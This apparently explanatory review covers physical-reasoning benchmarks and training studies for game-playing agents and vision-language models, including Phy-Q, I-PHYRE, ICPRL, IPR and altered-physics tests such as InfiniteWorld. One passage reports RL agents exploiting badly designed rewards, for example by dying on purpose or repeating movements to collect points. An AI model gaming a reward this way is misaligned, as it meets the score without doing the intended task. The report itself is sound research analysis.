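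*Z* = average of (*P*ₐ − *P*ₕ) / σₕ over 13 scenarios

Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 · *Z* / |*Z* of random play|

The subscript a stands for the agent and h for people. The average leaves out the two scenarios in which the player only has to hit the pig directly, once or several times. People score 100 on this scale and random play scores 0. The best agent, Bambirds, scored 14, which corresponds to about 6.3 standard deviations below the human average, compared with about 7.4 for random play. The score does not mean that Bambirds solved 14% as many puzzles as people did.

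Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to scenarios in which people perform similarly. Eagle's Wing, another competition winner, passed 11.4% of the puzzles in the 13 scenarios and Bambirds passed 10.2%, but Bambirds has the higher Phy-Q score.

The 20 people in the study were not experienced players, yet they solved almost every puzzle within five attempts and needed 1.86 on average. They did not go through the same training and testing as the agents, because adults already know how objects roll. Their results therefore show what performance is possible on these puzzles, but not how well people generalise from a few templates.

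### How far hand-written rules go

Researchers usually have to guess whether an agent is following a simple rule, but the rules of Phy-Q's hand-written agents are known. Their programmers wrote those rules without having seen the Phy-Q puzzles, so researchers can use the agents to measure how well simple rules work on new puzzles.

The simplest of these agents, Pig Shooter, picks a pig at random and fires at it. This works very well in the two scenarios that require only direct hits. In the other 13 it does slightly worse than random play, with a Phy-Q score of −2. More elaborate rules help exactly where they apply. Eagle's Wing and a third winner, Datalab, have a rule to shoot at round objects, and no other agent beat them in the rolling scenario. Bambirds looks for blocks that protect a pig, and it did best of the agents in the falling and path-clearing scenarios.

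These agents' overall lead in the broad test depends heavily on the two direct-hit scenarios. Without them, Eagle's Wing and Bambirds pass only about one puzzle in nine or ten, and two of the learning agents have higher Phy-Q scores than Datalab's 7. The agents' hand-written rules therefore fall far short of human performance. This small set of rules could not explain a learning agent that passed 80% of the broad test, although a much larger set might.

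In the rolling scenario, however, an agent could pass by following a single rule. Four of the scenario's six templates require a round block to roll into a pig, and two of these four are in the test. An agent that learned to fire at anything round could do the same in the new templates. The person who wrote such a rule knew that round things roll, but an agent can follow it just by recognising circles. Adding a template in which the round block rolls away from the pig would help distinguish an agent that understands rolling from one that only recognises circles.

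All PHYRE and Phy-Q templates also share the same gravity, so even the broad test cannot detect learned rules that work only at that strength of gravity.

### Harder skills and new combinations

Some puzzles require several physical rules at once. The companion benchmark *Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) arranges 15 capabilities in three levels. Level one covers the direct effect of a shot, which can move an object, break it or leave it in place. Level two covers rolling, falling, sliding and bouncing. Level three contains nine more complex capabilities, such as judging weight, finding the weak point of a structure and acting at the right moment. The benchmark has 65 templates, and agents again train on some templates for a capability and are tested on the others.

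The puzzles get harder from level to level, and random play passed 5.2%, 4.9% and 2.7% of them. A DQN agent trained on single templates finished training with average pass rates of 67%, 66% and 52%. On templates it had not trained on, it beat random play in all 15 capabilities but did worse than the hand-written agents and far worse than people.

Xue and colleagues propose that the higher levels depend on the capabilities below them. Rising difficulty fits this idea but does not establish it, since one task can be harder than another without depending on it. Levels one and two also barely differ in these figures. A better test would check whether an agent that has already learned rolling needs less practice to learn about weight.

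*I-PHYRE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) varies its block-removal puzzles in a more controlled way, dividing the 40 games into four groups. Agents train only on the basic group and then play the other three without further training.

| Group | What changes | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing; these are the training games | 92.4% |
| Noisy | A basic game with extra blocks as distractions | 90.0% |
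| Compositional | Two basic games or ideas in combination | 82.8% |
| Multi-ball | At least two balls that must all drop | 82.8% |

The noisy games are the most informative about shortcuts because the best solution to the basic game should still work. Two agents that plan all their moves in advance, one trained with PPO and the other with a related method, A2C, each solved nine of the ten basic games. In the noisy group, PPO solved eight and A2C only five. Random play also fell, from four games to two, because the distracting extra blocks create more ways to fail. As a check, Li and colleagues made ten more games like the basic ones but with different positions and angles, and A2C's average reward stayed the same.

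A2C therefore handles a shifted layout but often fails when a block is added. These failures look like the layout learning that the split is meant to expose, but some may come from a change in the agent's input. Each agent receives a list of the objects it can remove, and an extra block changes that list as well as the scene.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict from the opening scene whether a planned sequence of removals would succeed. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best classifier was right 87.5% of the time on the basic games, but only 57% to 60% of the time on the other groups. This drop may reflect having only ten training games more than a general limit of such classifiers. The compositional and multi-ball games are also harder in themselves, judging by human success rates.

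### These benchmarks since 2023

The Phy-Q, Hi-Phy and I-PHYRE results come from learning agents built between 2021 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current systems. At the time of their survey, Melnik and colleagues found no solutions to Phy-Q beyond those of its creators. Researchers have continued to use PHYRE, but often for other purposes. For example, *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025) uses PHYRE scenes to train a model of how objects move, but does not attempt the puzzles.

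*Causal-PIK* (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to predict the effect of a placement. It treats two placements as similar if they would push an object in a similar direction at a similar speed. After a failure, it can therefore rule out other placements that would have the same effect, even if they are far from the failed one on the screen. The method solved PHYRE puzzles in fewer attempts than earlier methods that predict motion.

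Part of Causal-PIK's success comes from a simulator that the researchers supplied. Before its first attempt at a puzzle, the method tries nine placements in a simulation with some random error, and before each later attempt it simulates its five best candidates. These simulations do not count as attempts. Bakhtin and colleagues had discouraged agents from running the real simulator internally, because such an agent can search for a solution without having learned any physics. Causal-PIK's simulation is inexact and its predictions of similarity are learned, so it falls between an agent that runs the real simulator and one that relies only on learned physics. Its low number of attempts is good evidence that it searches efficiently, but weaker evidence that it learned the physics from the training puzzles.

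Tests of VLMs have largely dropped the distinction between familiar and new templates. DeepPHY trains no models, so it combines PHYRE's two test sets into one set of 1,000 puzzles. Restoring the original split would not help much, because PHYRE's templates have been public since 2019. To test broad generalisation in a leading model of late 2026, researchers would need unpublished templates and a second baseline, alongside random play, that uses a fixed list of popular placements.

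## Whether training on play carries over to other tasks and games

When researchers train a model themselves, they know what it has practised and can choose how the test differs. Three recent studies did this with VLMs and reached conflicting conclusions. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained models on towers of blocks and found that what the models learned did not reliably carry over to closely related tasks. In the *ICPRL* study, Xu and colleagues trained on two sets of physics puzzles and report better play in games the model had never practised. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent called IPR on more than 1,000 games and report that it plays unseen games better the more games it trains on.

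### Four tasks with a tower of blocks

Many psychologists believe children learn how objects behave by handling them, not just by watching. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested whether this also holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. They expected a model trained by trial and error in a simulator to generalise better than one trained on worked examples.

Each picture shows a stack of coloured cubes from the same camera angle. One cube is out of place, either off-centre on top of the stack or on the floor beside it.

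| Task | Misplaced cube | Answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | On top | Yes or no: is the tower stable? | 1 |
| Shift top | On top | One number: how far to move it left or right | 20 |
| Shift floor | On the floor | One number: how far to move it left or right | 20 |
| Lift floor | On the floor | Two numbers: how far sideways and how far up | 20 |

A correct judgement earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and an answer that the software cannot read costs 1. The reward for a move depends on *d*, the distance between the cube's final position and the ideal one:

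stable tower: reward = 20 · *e*^(−*d*²)

unstable tower: reward = 2 · *e*^(−*d*²) − 2

A perfect move earns 20 points, and a move that leaves the tower unstable earns between −2 and 0. An unreadable answer loses 5 points. In the lifting task, the model also loses up to 4 points for putting the cube inside the tower or below the floor.

In the RL condition, the model produced 16 answers to each picture, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In the other condition, the model learned to reproduce the best answer. Both conditions used 10,000 pictures per task for training and another 10,000 for testing. The RL condition involved very little interaction, since each attempt consisted of one picture, one answer and a score, and the model never saw the tower stand or fall.

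### Scores on the other tasks

The table gives the trained models' average scores on all four tasks, with the RL score first and the score after worked examples second.

| Trained on | Tested on judging | Tested on shifting top | Tested on shifting floor | Tested on lifting floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.626 / 12.170 | −0.373 / −0.373 | −0.723 / −0.759 |
| Shift top | 0.788 / 0.624 | 19.999 / 20 | −0.152 / −0.256 | −0.535 / −0.582 |
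| Shift floor | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.042 / −0.06 | 19.998 / 20 | 3.738 / −5 |
| Lift floor | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.75 / −0.214 | 5.396 / 19.316 | 17.313 / 19.86 |

All the models did well on the task they had practised, but for all four tasks, the models trained with RL scored at least slightly lower than those trained on worked examples.

The clearest failure to carry over is between the two shifting tasks. After RL on the top cube, the model scored 19.999 out of 20 on that task but −0.152 when the cube lay on the floor. Both tasks require a single number in the same range, and they differ mainly in that the floor cube is farther from the centre. The model had not learned a general rule relating visible distance to the required number. However, this failure concerns geometry more than physics, because a player can line up two cubes without knowing which towers fall.

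Several other low scores come from badly formatted answers. The model that learned from examples to shift the floor cube scored exactly −5 on lifting, so it apparently never gave two readable numbers. The model trained with RL on lifting often gave two numbers when the shifting task asked for one. Its shifting score rises from 5.4 to 12.8 if only readable answers count. The same model scored worse than guessing on judging (−0.264) because 5,770 of its 10,000 answers were unreadable, and 74% of the rest were correct.

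Some of the better scores are also hard to interpret. The two models trained to judge stability scored 10.6 and 12.2 when they had to shift the top cube, but many of these towers are already stable, so a model can earn points by leaving the cube where it is. Both models scored exactly −0.373 on the floor cube, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time, possibly zero.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report slight carry-over from the task of shifting the top cube to the task of judging stability, since both depend on how far that cube is off-centre. They give the score after RL as 0.788 in their table and appendix but 0.624 in their main text. The correct score is probably 0.788, because 0.624 is also the score after worked examples. Even 0.788 overstates the effect of training, because the model judged stability better than chance before training on any towers.

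The researchers also tested the models on 100 photographs of real wooden towers. The two models trained to judge stability were right 60% and 59% of the time, and the others between 31% and 57%. All of them did worse than the average person. With so few photographs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

### What the models may have learned about towers

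A model may contain the information it needs for a task without using it in its answers. To check, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes could predict whether a tower was stable and how far its top cube was off-centre. They worked even on the untrained model, whose own answers were much less accurate, and neither kind of training changed the probes' accuracy much. The researchers conclude that the models have the competence to solve the tasks but don't turn it into good performance.

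But as the researchers point out, the probes may have succeeded for a simpler reason. The camera and the size of the cubes never change, so a cube that sticks out too far covers pixels that would otherwise show the background. A small set of pixels along the picture's horizontal centre line is enough to determine whether the tower is stable. A probe could succeed by detecting colour in certain places, and the trained models could have reached 94% or 97% on judging this way too. Varying the camera's distance and angle would make this cue much less useful.

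Better evidence of carry-over comes from how quickly a model learns its next task. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, various amounts of practice at shifting the top cube, then trained each version on worked examples of judging stability. The versions that had learned cube-shifting from examples beat guessing after five training steps, while a model without this practice needed 25 steps to match guessing. Some of this head start came from already knowing the answer format, but after 100 steps all of the unpractised model's answers were readable and it was still less accurate.

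The practised models had therefore learned something reusable, but it may have been only where to find the top cube in these pictures, which would help with any question about that cube. A good control would be to train a model to name the top cube's colour and then test whether this also speeds up learning to judge stability.

Practising longer with RL helped the model less on the new task. After 2,000 steps of RL on shifting and 100 steps on judging, the model was right 74.9% of the time, but after 10,000 steps of RL it was right only 58.8% of the time. Models that had practised on worked examples ended between 77.8% and 84.4%. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues extended RL to 48,000 steps, the older model lost the little carry-over it had shown between tasks.

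Several other methods did little or nothing to improve generalisation. In one, the older model trained on shifting the floor cube and then on judging towers with a misplaced top cube. These tasks covered both the kind of answer and the kind of picture needed to shift the top cube, but the model still could not do that task. In another, Qwen3-VL-8B saw the results of two moves before choosing a third. It learned this three-picture task well but could not do the single-picture version, and a model trained on the single-picture version could not do the three-picture one. Longer reasoning did not help the older model. A 32-billion-parameter model carried over nothing useful after RL and only a little after training on worked examples.

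These results are evidence that a short period of training on one task, with a fixed camera and answer format, mostly produces skill at that task. They are weaker evidence about whether interaction can teach physics, because the models interacted so little during training.

### From two puzzle sets to four other games

*ICPRL* uses DeepPHY's six environments and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Xu and colleagues trained on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then tested on Kinetix, billiards, Angry Birds and Cut the Rope with no further training. They used two separate models, both built from small versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

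The policy model learned by RL from sequences of attempts at the same puzzle. Its input included the earlier failures, so the training rewarded it for changing its approach after them. The world model learned to estimate whether an action would succeed and to describe what would happen. For each training puzzle, the researchers collected equal numbers of successful and failed actions, ran them in the simulator and had a larger VLM describe the results. People then corrected the descriptions.

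During a test, the policy model proposes actions by producing 32 samples, some of which may be identical. In PHYRE, I-PHYRE and Angry Birds, the world model then rates each proposal together with slightly altered versions of it:

score = 0.75 · *p*(action) + 0.25 · average *p*(altered actions)

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success. Suppose one placement of a ball has an estimated chance of 0.8, but nearby placements average only 0.2. That placement scores 0.65. Another placement with a chance of 0.7, whose neighbours also average 0.7, scores 0.70. The search ranks it higher because a small error would do less harm. In the other three games, the world model makes eight estimates for each action, and the search lowers an action's score if the estimates disagree.

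The table gives success rates in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version. The scores for PHYRE and I-PHYRE come from puzzles that Xu and colleagues held back from training.

| Environment | Random play | Before training | Trained policy | Policy and world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, ten tries | 10.80 | 10.10 | 43.17 | 45.56 |
| I-PHYRE, ten tries | 53.33 | 32.42 | 90.00 | 93.33 |
| Kinetix | 21.40 | 13.51 | 19.18 | 18.96 |
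| Billiards, fifteen shots | 48.00 | 26.50 | 69.00 | 71.00 |
| Angry Birds | 17.65 | 20.59 | 45.61 | 47.06 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.36 | 9.09 | 17.05 | 21.20 |

Training improved the model in all four new games, but in Kinetix it still performed worse than random play. Xu and colleagues explain that Kinetix requires fine control of connected parts, while the other environments mostly involve the movement of whole objects.

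The billiards score is weak evidence that the trained model understands physics. The model never potted the nine-ball on its first shot but had done so by its fifteenth in 71% of games. In the original DeepPHY tests, GPT-4o-mini won every game by repeating one command. Xu and colleagues emphasise that their model more than doubled GPT-o3's billiards score, but their comparison leaves out GPT-4o-mini.

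Angry Birds provides the best evidence of carry-over. The trained model completed 16 of the 34 levels, compared with 7 before training and 6 for random play. Most of the gain seems to come from PHYRE. With the world model included, a model trained on PHYRE alone completed 44.1% of the Angry Birds levels, while one trained on I-PHYRE alone completed 26.5%. In both PHYRE and Angry Birds, the player must predict what a moving body will hit, whereas I-PHYRE is mainly about removing blocks at the right time. One would expect this difference if the model had learned something about collisions, but it could also come from the amount of training, since PHYRE offers many more puzzles to practise on.

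The model may also have learned how to use repeated tries. On I-PHYRE, the trained model solved 13.3% of the puzzles on its first try, fewer than random play, and 90% by its tenth. The untrained model solved 32.4% on its first try and no more with further tries.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter model on I-PHYRE solutions that worked at once, and another on records in which the solution usually came after several failures. The first version solved 35.6% of the puzzles on its first try and still 35.6% after ten tries. The second solved only 12.2% on its first try but 50% after ten.

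Xu and colleagues conclude that their agent acquires the physical dynamics of a new environment "in-context", meaning from the attempts in its input and without further training. But an agent could also learn from failures without learning physics. If it has learned to read the list of failed actions and choose something sufficiently different, it will do better in any game that allows several tries. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the agent a record of failures from an unrelated puzzle. If its later tries improve just as much, it is not using the record's information about how objects move.

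The world model added little in the new games. It raised the score by 1.5 points in Angry Birds, 2 in billiards and 4 in Cut the Rope, and lowered it slightly in Kinetix. Even on I-PHYRE, the rise from 90% to 93.3% would be only one more solved puzzle if the test set has about 30 puzzles, as the spacing of the scores suggests. Most of the improvement came from training the policy rather than from explicitly predicting what an action would do.

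### A shared action code for 1,000 games

Zhang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 863 games for old consoles, 134 browser games and three commercial games, including Portal 2 and Minecraft. They chose many of the console games because movement in them, such as jumping under gravity, follows clear physical rules, and labelled each game with its main physical mechanism.

An agent that learns so many games at once has to deal with conflicting controls. The "up" button may move a character in one game and tilt the camera in another. A word such as "jump" has a more consistent meaning but does not specify how high or how fast. IPR therefore uses PhysCode, a vocabulary of 256 action codes. To learn the codes, a network receives pictures from a game, a short description of the player's action, and the optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. It must choose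 a code that helps predict a later frame, so actions with similar visible effects should receive similar codes, whichever button triggers them.

IPR combines these codes with a world model and a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step, the VLM proposes eight sequences of codes, the world model predicts where each would lead and how much reward it would bring, and the agent carries out the best one. During training, RL makes the VLM more likely to propose sequences with a high predicted reward.

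For the main transfer test, Zhang and colleagues held back 50 games from every stage of training. (Their supplement gives the number as 20 in one place and 50 in another.) They trained versions of IPR on increasingly large sets of games and tested each version on the held-out games. Versions trained on more games survived longer, explored more and made more progress towards the games' goals. The gains from adding games were largest when there were few training games.

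The training sets had a similar mix of mechanisms and genres, so the improvement probably comes from the number and variety of games rather than from a change in their type. The improvement shows that experience carries over, but not which part of it does. Many console games reward the same habits, such as running to the right, firing constantly and avoiding anything that approaches. An agent could learn these habits more thoroughly from 500 games than from 50 without learning more about gravity.

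The agent may also have had some information about the new games' controls before it was tested on them. According to the supplement, IPR translates its codes into button presses with a separate table for each game, which it learns from human play and short calibration runs. But the supplement also describes the held-out tests as free of game-specific calibration, so it is unclear whether the held-out games had their own tables.

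### Predicting frames in new games

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction instead of play. They trained world models on 200 games and had them predict features of the next frame in ten new games. The models differed only in how they represented the player's actions.

| Action format | Cosine similarity (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
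|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 0.9784 | 0.0430 | 0.1153 |
| Words | 0.9790 | 0.0418 | 0.1132 |
| PhysCode | 0.9798 | 0.0403 | 0.1212 |

Zhang and colleagues say that PhysCode transfers more reliably than the other formats, but its overall advantage is small and does not appear on every measure. Its squared error is about 4% lower than that of words, while its absolute error is about 7% higher. Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so PhysCode seems to make fewer large errors and more small ones. It also did better on all three measures of picture quality when the models predicted whole images.

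The error on new games was also about twice as large as on familiar ones. With PhysCode, the squared error rose from 0.0204 to 0.0403, and the other two formats had similar increases. One frame of a game usually resembles the next, which may partly explain the cosine similarities near 0.98. Comparing them with the score of a predictor that assumes nothing will change would show how much of the similarity comes from modelling movement.

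To test whether shared physics helps, Zhang and colleagues sorted games into four groups by their main mechanism. They trained a world model on 20 games from each group and tested it on new games from all four. The table gives the cosine similarity between predicted and actual features.

| Trained on | Projectile games | Gravity games | Inertia games | Impulse games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
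| Gravity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Inertia | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Impulse | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The average score is 0.96 when the training and test games share a physical mechanism and 0.93 when they don't. Matching physics seems to help, but which games the model trained on matters at least as much. Training on projectile games gave the best or joint-best result in every column. Training on inertia games gave the second-lowest score on inertia games, ahead of only gravity training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that projectile and impulse games may already teach inertia.

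They also take this result as evidence that PhysCode captures reusable physical mechanisms. But according to their supplement, the world models in this test used the word-based action format. The test may show that knowledge of a mechanism carries over between games, but not that PhysCode is responsible.

### Reaching the goal with ordinary RL

Zhang and colleagues also compared IPR with other agents on 200 games from their collection. The action code had trained on the whole collection, so this comparison did not test unseen games. The scores are human-normalised, and "goal" means progress towards the game's own objective.

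| Agent | Survival | Exploration | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B without IPR | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5, told to pursue the goal | 0.108 | 0.185 | 0.371 |
| PPO, rewarded for exploring | 0.114 | 0.190 | 0.609 |
| IPR | 0.252 | 1.173 | 0.493 |

IPR did best at survival and had the best average rank across the three measures, but all three versions of PPO beat it at reaching the goal, with scores between 0.534 and 0.609. PPO does not predict future frames, so an agent did not need IPR's explicit predictions to score well in these games.

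The exact size of PPO's lead over IPR means little, because a single game can strongly affect the average. In one fighting game, people scored 400 points, IPR 1,200 and PPO 13,900. Unless Zhang and colleagues capped extreme values, which is optional according to their supplement, PPO's normalised score in that game would be 34.75. This score alone would add 0.17 to an average over 200 games, which is more than the whole gap between PPO and IPR. PPO's lead does not depend only on such outliers, since it also had a better average rank in reaching goals (6.9 against 8.5).

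PPO's higher score doesn't show that it understood the games better either. Zhang and colleagues saw RL agents exploit badly designed rewards, for example by dying on purpose or repeating a movement to collect points. Such an agent can beat a human score through behavior that is useless in any other game.

Prediction did better in a smaller comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the same VLM on 200 games and validated them on 20 games that none had practised. IPR's goal score was 1.34, against 1.23 for the version trained with PPO and 1.22 for a version that used IPR's RL method without the world model. IPR also explored much more, although the two versions without a world model survived longer. The gain in goal score is modest, but this comparison isolates the world model's contribution better than the one on 200 games.

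### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines success. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues wanted a model that had mastered one task to do well on a related one, so they regard a small gain as very limited generalisation. Xu and colleagues count an improvement over the untrained model as success. The older block-tower model's faster learning of a second task would be a success by this more generous standard, while 21% in Cut the Rope would be a failure by the stricter one.

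| Study | Training | What changes in the test | Main sign of carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues | One tower task at a time | The question, the cube's position or the answer format | A high score on the new task |
| Xu and colleagues | Two puzzle sets | The whole game, but with similar menus and labels | More solved levels than before training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to several hundred games | The whole game, often within a familiar genre | Better play as training games are added |

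The training also differs in variety, and the results are consistent with more varied training carrying over better. Practice on a single tower task carried over very little. Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did better in all four new games after training on both puzzle sets than after training on either one alone, and IPR improved as the number of games grew. Training on two tower tasks did not produce the missing third skill, but two tower tasks are far less varied than hundreds of games.

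Models may adapt more easily to a new game than to a new type of question. The tower models had to switch between answering with yes or no, one number and two numbers, and many of their answers were unreadable. DeepPHY's games are presented in formats similar to one another, so training on two of them can also teach a model the format, which would help it in the other four.

Exposure to a game can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) tests whether putting a solved example from a simple game in the prompt, without any training, helps VLMs answer questions about real-world scenes. Several of the four models became better at reasoning about constraints, but all four became worse at perceiving fine details. Average accuracy fell slightly, so the overall score alone would not show the improvement.

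None of the three training studies changed a physics parameter while keeping the rest of the game the same. Zhang and colleagues came closest in a further analysis that compared transfer across several kinds of change. Training on games with different camera views, genres or cause-and-effect rules tended to improve performance in the new games, but training on games with different physical principles often made it worse, because what the model had learned conflicted with how things moved in the new game.

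## Worlds with altered physical laws

If the laws of motion change, everyday knowledge of physics can produce wrong answers, and experimenters can use those answers to find out what a model relies on. In one video from *InfiniteWorld*, a benchmark from October 2026, an object bounces higher each time it hits the floor. The model has to estimate the ratio of a bounce's height to the height of the previous bounce, which is 1.69 in this video. For a real ball, the ratio is below 1 because the ball loses energy when it hits the floor.

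The ratio of successive bounce heights depends on a parameter called restitution, the speed just after a bounce divided by the speed just before it. A body that leaves the floor at speed *v* rises to a height of *v*²/(2*g*), so if the restitution is *e*, each bounce is *e*² times as high as the last. An ordinary ball with *e* = 0.8 rises to 64% of its previous height. In the altered video, *e* is 1.3, so each bounce is 1.69 times as high as the last.

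A model that answers 0.64 here is probably relying on prior knowledge of balls, while one that answers 1.7 has probably measured the bounces. If the ball were ordinary, both methods would give 0.64, so the answer wouldn't show which one the model used. The altered video helps to interpret only answers that match one of these methods, and an answer of 5, for example, matches neither.

### The same question with and without the video

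*InfiniteWorld* contains 15,229 questions about 3,382 simulated videos. About a third of the questions concern scenes with ordinary physics. In the rest, the researchers changed one or two of six factors: the direction of gravity, its strength, friction, restitution, a damping force that grows with speed, and a sideways deflection that depends on the direction of motion. In four tasks, the models name the altered factor, estimate a quantity, compare an object's height at two moments, or compare the motion with what would happen on Earth. In a fifth, they see two videos from one altered world and decide whether a third comes from the same world.

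Each model answers the same question without any video, with twelve frames in order, and with the same frames shuffled. (Two further versions use frames that a video-generating model has redrawn.) The comparison gives two measures:

visual gain = score with ordered frames − score without video

order effect = score with ordered frames − score with shuffled frames

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.65% without video, 43.75% with shuffled frames and 55.90% with ordered frames. Its visual gain, the difference between ordered frames and no video, was 19.25 percentage points. Its order effect, the difference between ordered and shuffled frames, was 12.15 points. Shuffled frames still raised its score by 7.10 points over no video, perhaps because even a single frame can show a ball floating in mid-air.

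The order effect is better evidence that a model follows motion than the visual gain is. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, gained 14.13 points from the frames but lost only 2.19 points when they were shuffled, so most of its gain came from information that doesn't depend on their order. Some of this information may be about the layout rather than the physics. The generator used different scene templates for different factors, such as staircases for altered bounce, so a model that sees a staircase might guess that the question is about bouncing.

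The next table covers the task of naming the altered factor. Each question has four options, one of which is that the physics is normal. The first two columns show how often the models chose that option in altered scenes, where it is always wrong. The last column shows how often they chose it in normal scenes, where it is right, and is calculated from each model's total score on the task. All figures are percentages, and every column except the first is for ordered frames.

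| Model | "Normal" in altered scenes, no video | "Normal" in altered scenes | Correct factor in altered scenes | "Normal" in normal scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.3 | 10.1 | 59.1 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8 | 4.7 | 52.9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.4 | 20.9 | 33.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.4 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 63 |
| Gemma4-12B | 39.4 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.8 | 63.7 | 21.3 | 91 |

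*InfiniteWorld* concludes that the models have a persistent preference for familiar physics. This is clearly true of Qwen3.8-27B, which called nearly two thirds of the altered scenes normal even after seeing them. But the two strongest models tend to report altered physics instead. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely gave the everyday answer in either altered or normal scenes, so its low rate of everyday answers comes largely from a tendency to report an alteration. The wording of the question may encourage this, since the models were asked which aspect of physics "behaves differently from normal Earth physics".

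A fairer measure is how much more often a model answers "normal" for normal scenes than for altered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer for 37% of normal scenes and 10% of altered ones, so it can evidently detect a difference. For Gemma4-12B the rates were 36% and 33%, so the video hardly affected its answer.

Scores on some of the other tasks are weak evidence of visual or physical understanding. The researchers looked for simple rules that use only the text of the question. On the height task, which compares an object's height at two moments, always answering "the same height" scores 47.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the video. Answering with a few fixed numbers scores 58.4% on the estimation task, where Sol scored 51.6%. The researchers chose these rules after seeing the correct answers, so a model could not have known which would work, though its answers may happen to follow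 them. The height task also asks about exact times, such as 0.69 seconds, although the frames have no time stamps.

Recognising which factor has changed is easier than recognising how much it has changed. When the third video came from the same altered world as the first two, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the match 86% of the time. When the third video had the same kind of alteration in a different amount, Sol detected the difference only 32% of the time. An agent that has to act needs the amount, as in the launcher example.

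*InfiniteWorld* also cites InPhyRe, a benchmark that requires models to learn altered collision rules from demonstrations. Its creators, Sreekumar and Boddeti, found that large multimodal models struggle with this.

### Exploring a room without a task

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking the model about altered physics, which would prompt it to look for something strange. Its framework, LongChang, places a language model in a room simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine, containing balls, boxes and coloured floor tiles. The model receives the positions and movements of the objects as text, and it can push, throw, carry and release them, wait, or build devices such as a pendulum. It is told to explore freely and report what it learns, within 100 turns.

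One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and the other 14 each have one altered law. In one scene, an object of mass *m* falls with an acceleration of 9.81/√*m*, so an object of mass 4 accelerates half as fast as one of mass 1. Other laws look more like arcade-game rules. For example, every third collision between the red and the blue ball makes both jump.

Another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judges the final report against the true law and the full record of the exploration. A run counts as a discovery only if the report identifies the law correctly and the experiments support every claim in the report.

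GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other eleven models made none. The percentages are consistent with three runs per scene, which would mean 7 discoveries in 42 runs. GPT-6-Astra named the right law in 8 runs, and the judge found 41 of its 42 reports well supported. Most of its failures were therefore well-supported but incomplete reports. For instance, in a scene where red balls attract each other, it showed that the two balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls.

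The other models scored zero, but Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 7 runs, almost as often as GPT-6-Astra. None of its reports passed the evidence check, which covers every claim in a report. Claude Opus 5 may have made more claims that could fail, because it explored for 86 turns on average, compared with 39 for GPT-6-Astra. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models with the best-supported reports. Rejudging the reports with a model from another company would show whether this affected the result.

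Some models saw the effect of an altered law but did not investigate it. In one scene, a constant force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw pauses the force for ten seconds. GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue ball when the red ball started to move. It postponed its planned collision, measured the delay and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also restart the pause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan. It gave up after 11 turns on average, which left little time to investigate.

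Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 did not help GPT-6-Astra, which still stopped after about 40 turns and made discoveries in 14.3% of runs.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the room might contain laws beyond ordinary physics, asked it to find and test them, and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6% (12 of 42 runs). The increase of five runs could be chance, and because the researchers added the task and the clue together, the result does not show which one helped. But GPT-6-Astra still failed in the other 30 runs, even though it knew what to look for, so the lack of a task can explain only some of its failures.

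### False alarms and rival explanations

The scene with ordinary physics tests whether models report strange laws that aren't there. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this scene (36.1%) because they claimed a nonexistent anomaly or explained ordinary events without enough evidence. It rejected none from GPT-6-Astra and all three from each of GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled farther on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

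Without this control, a model that suspects a new law everywhere might look perceptive. In altered scenes it would sometimes be right.

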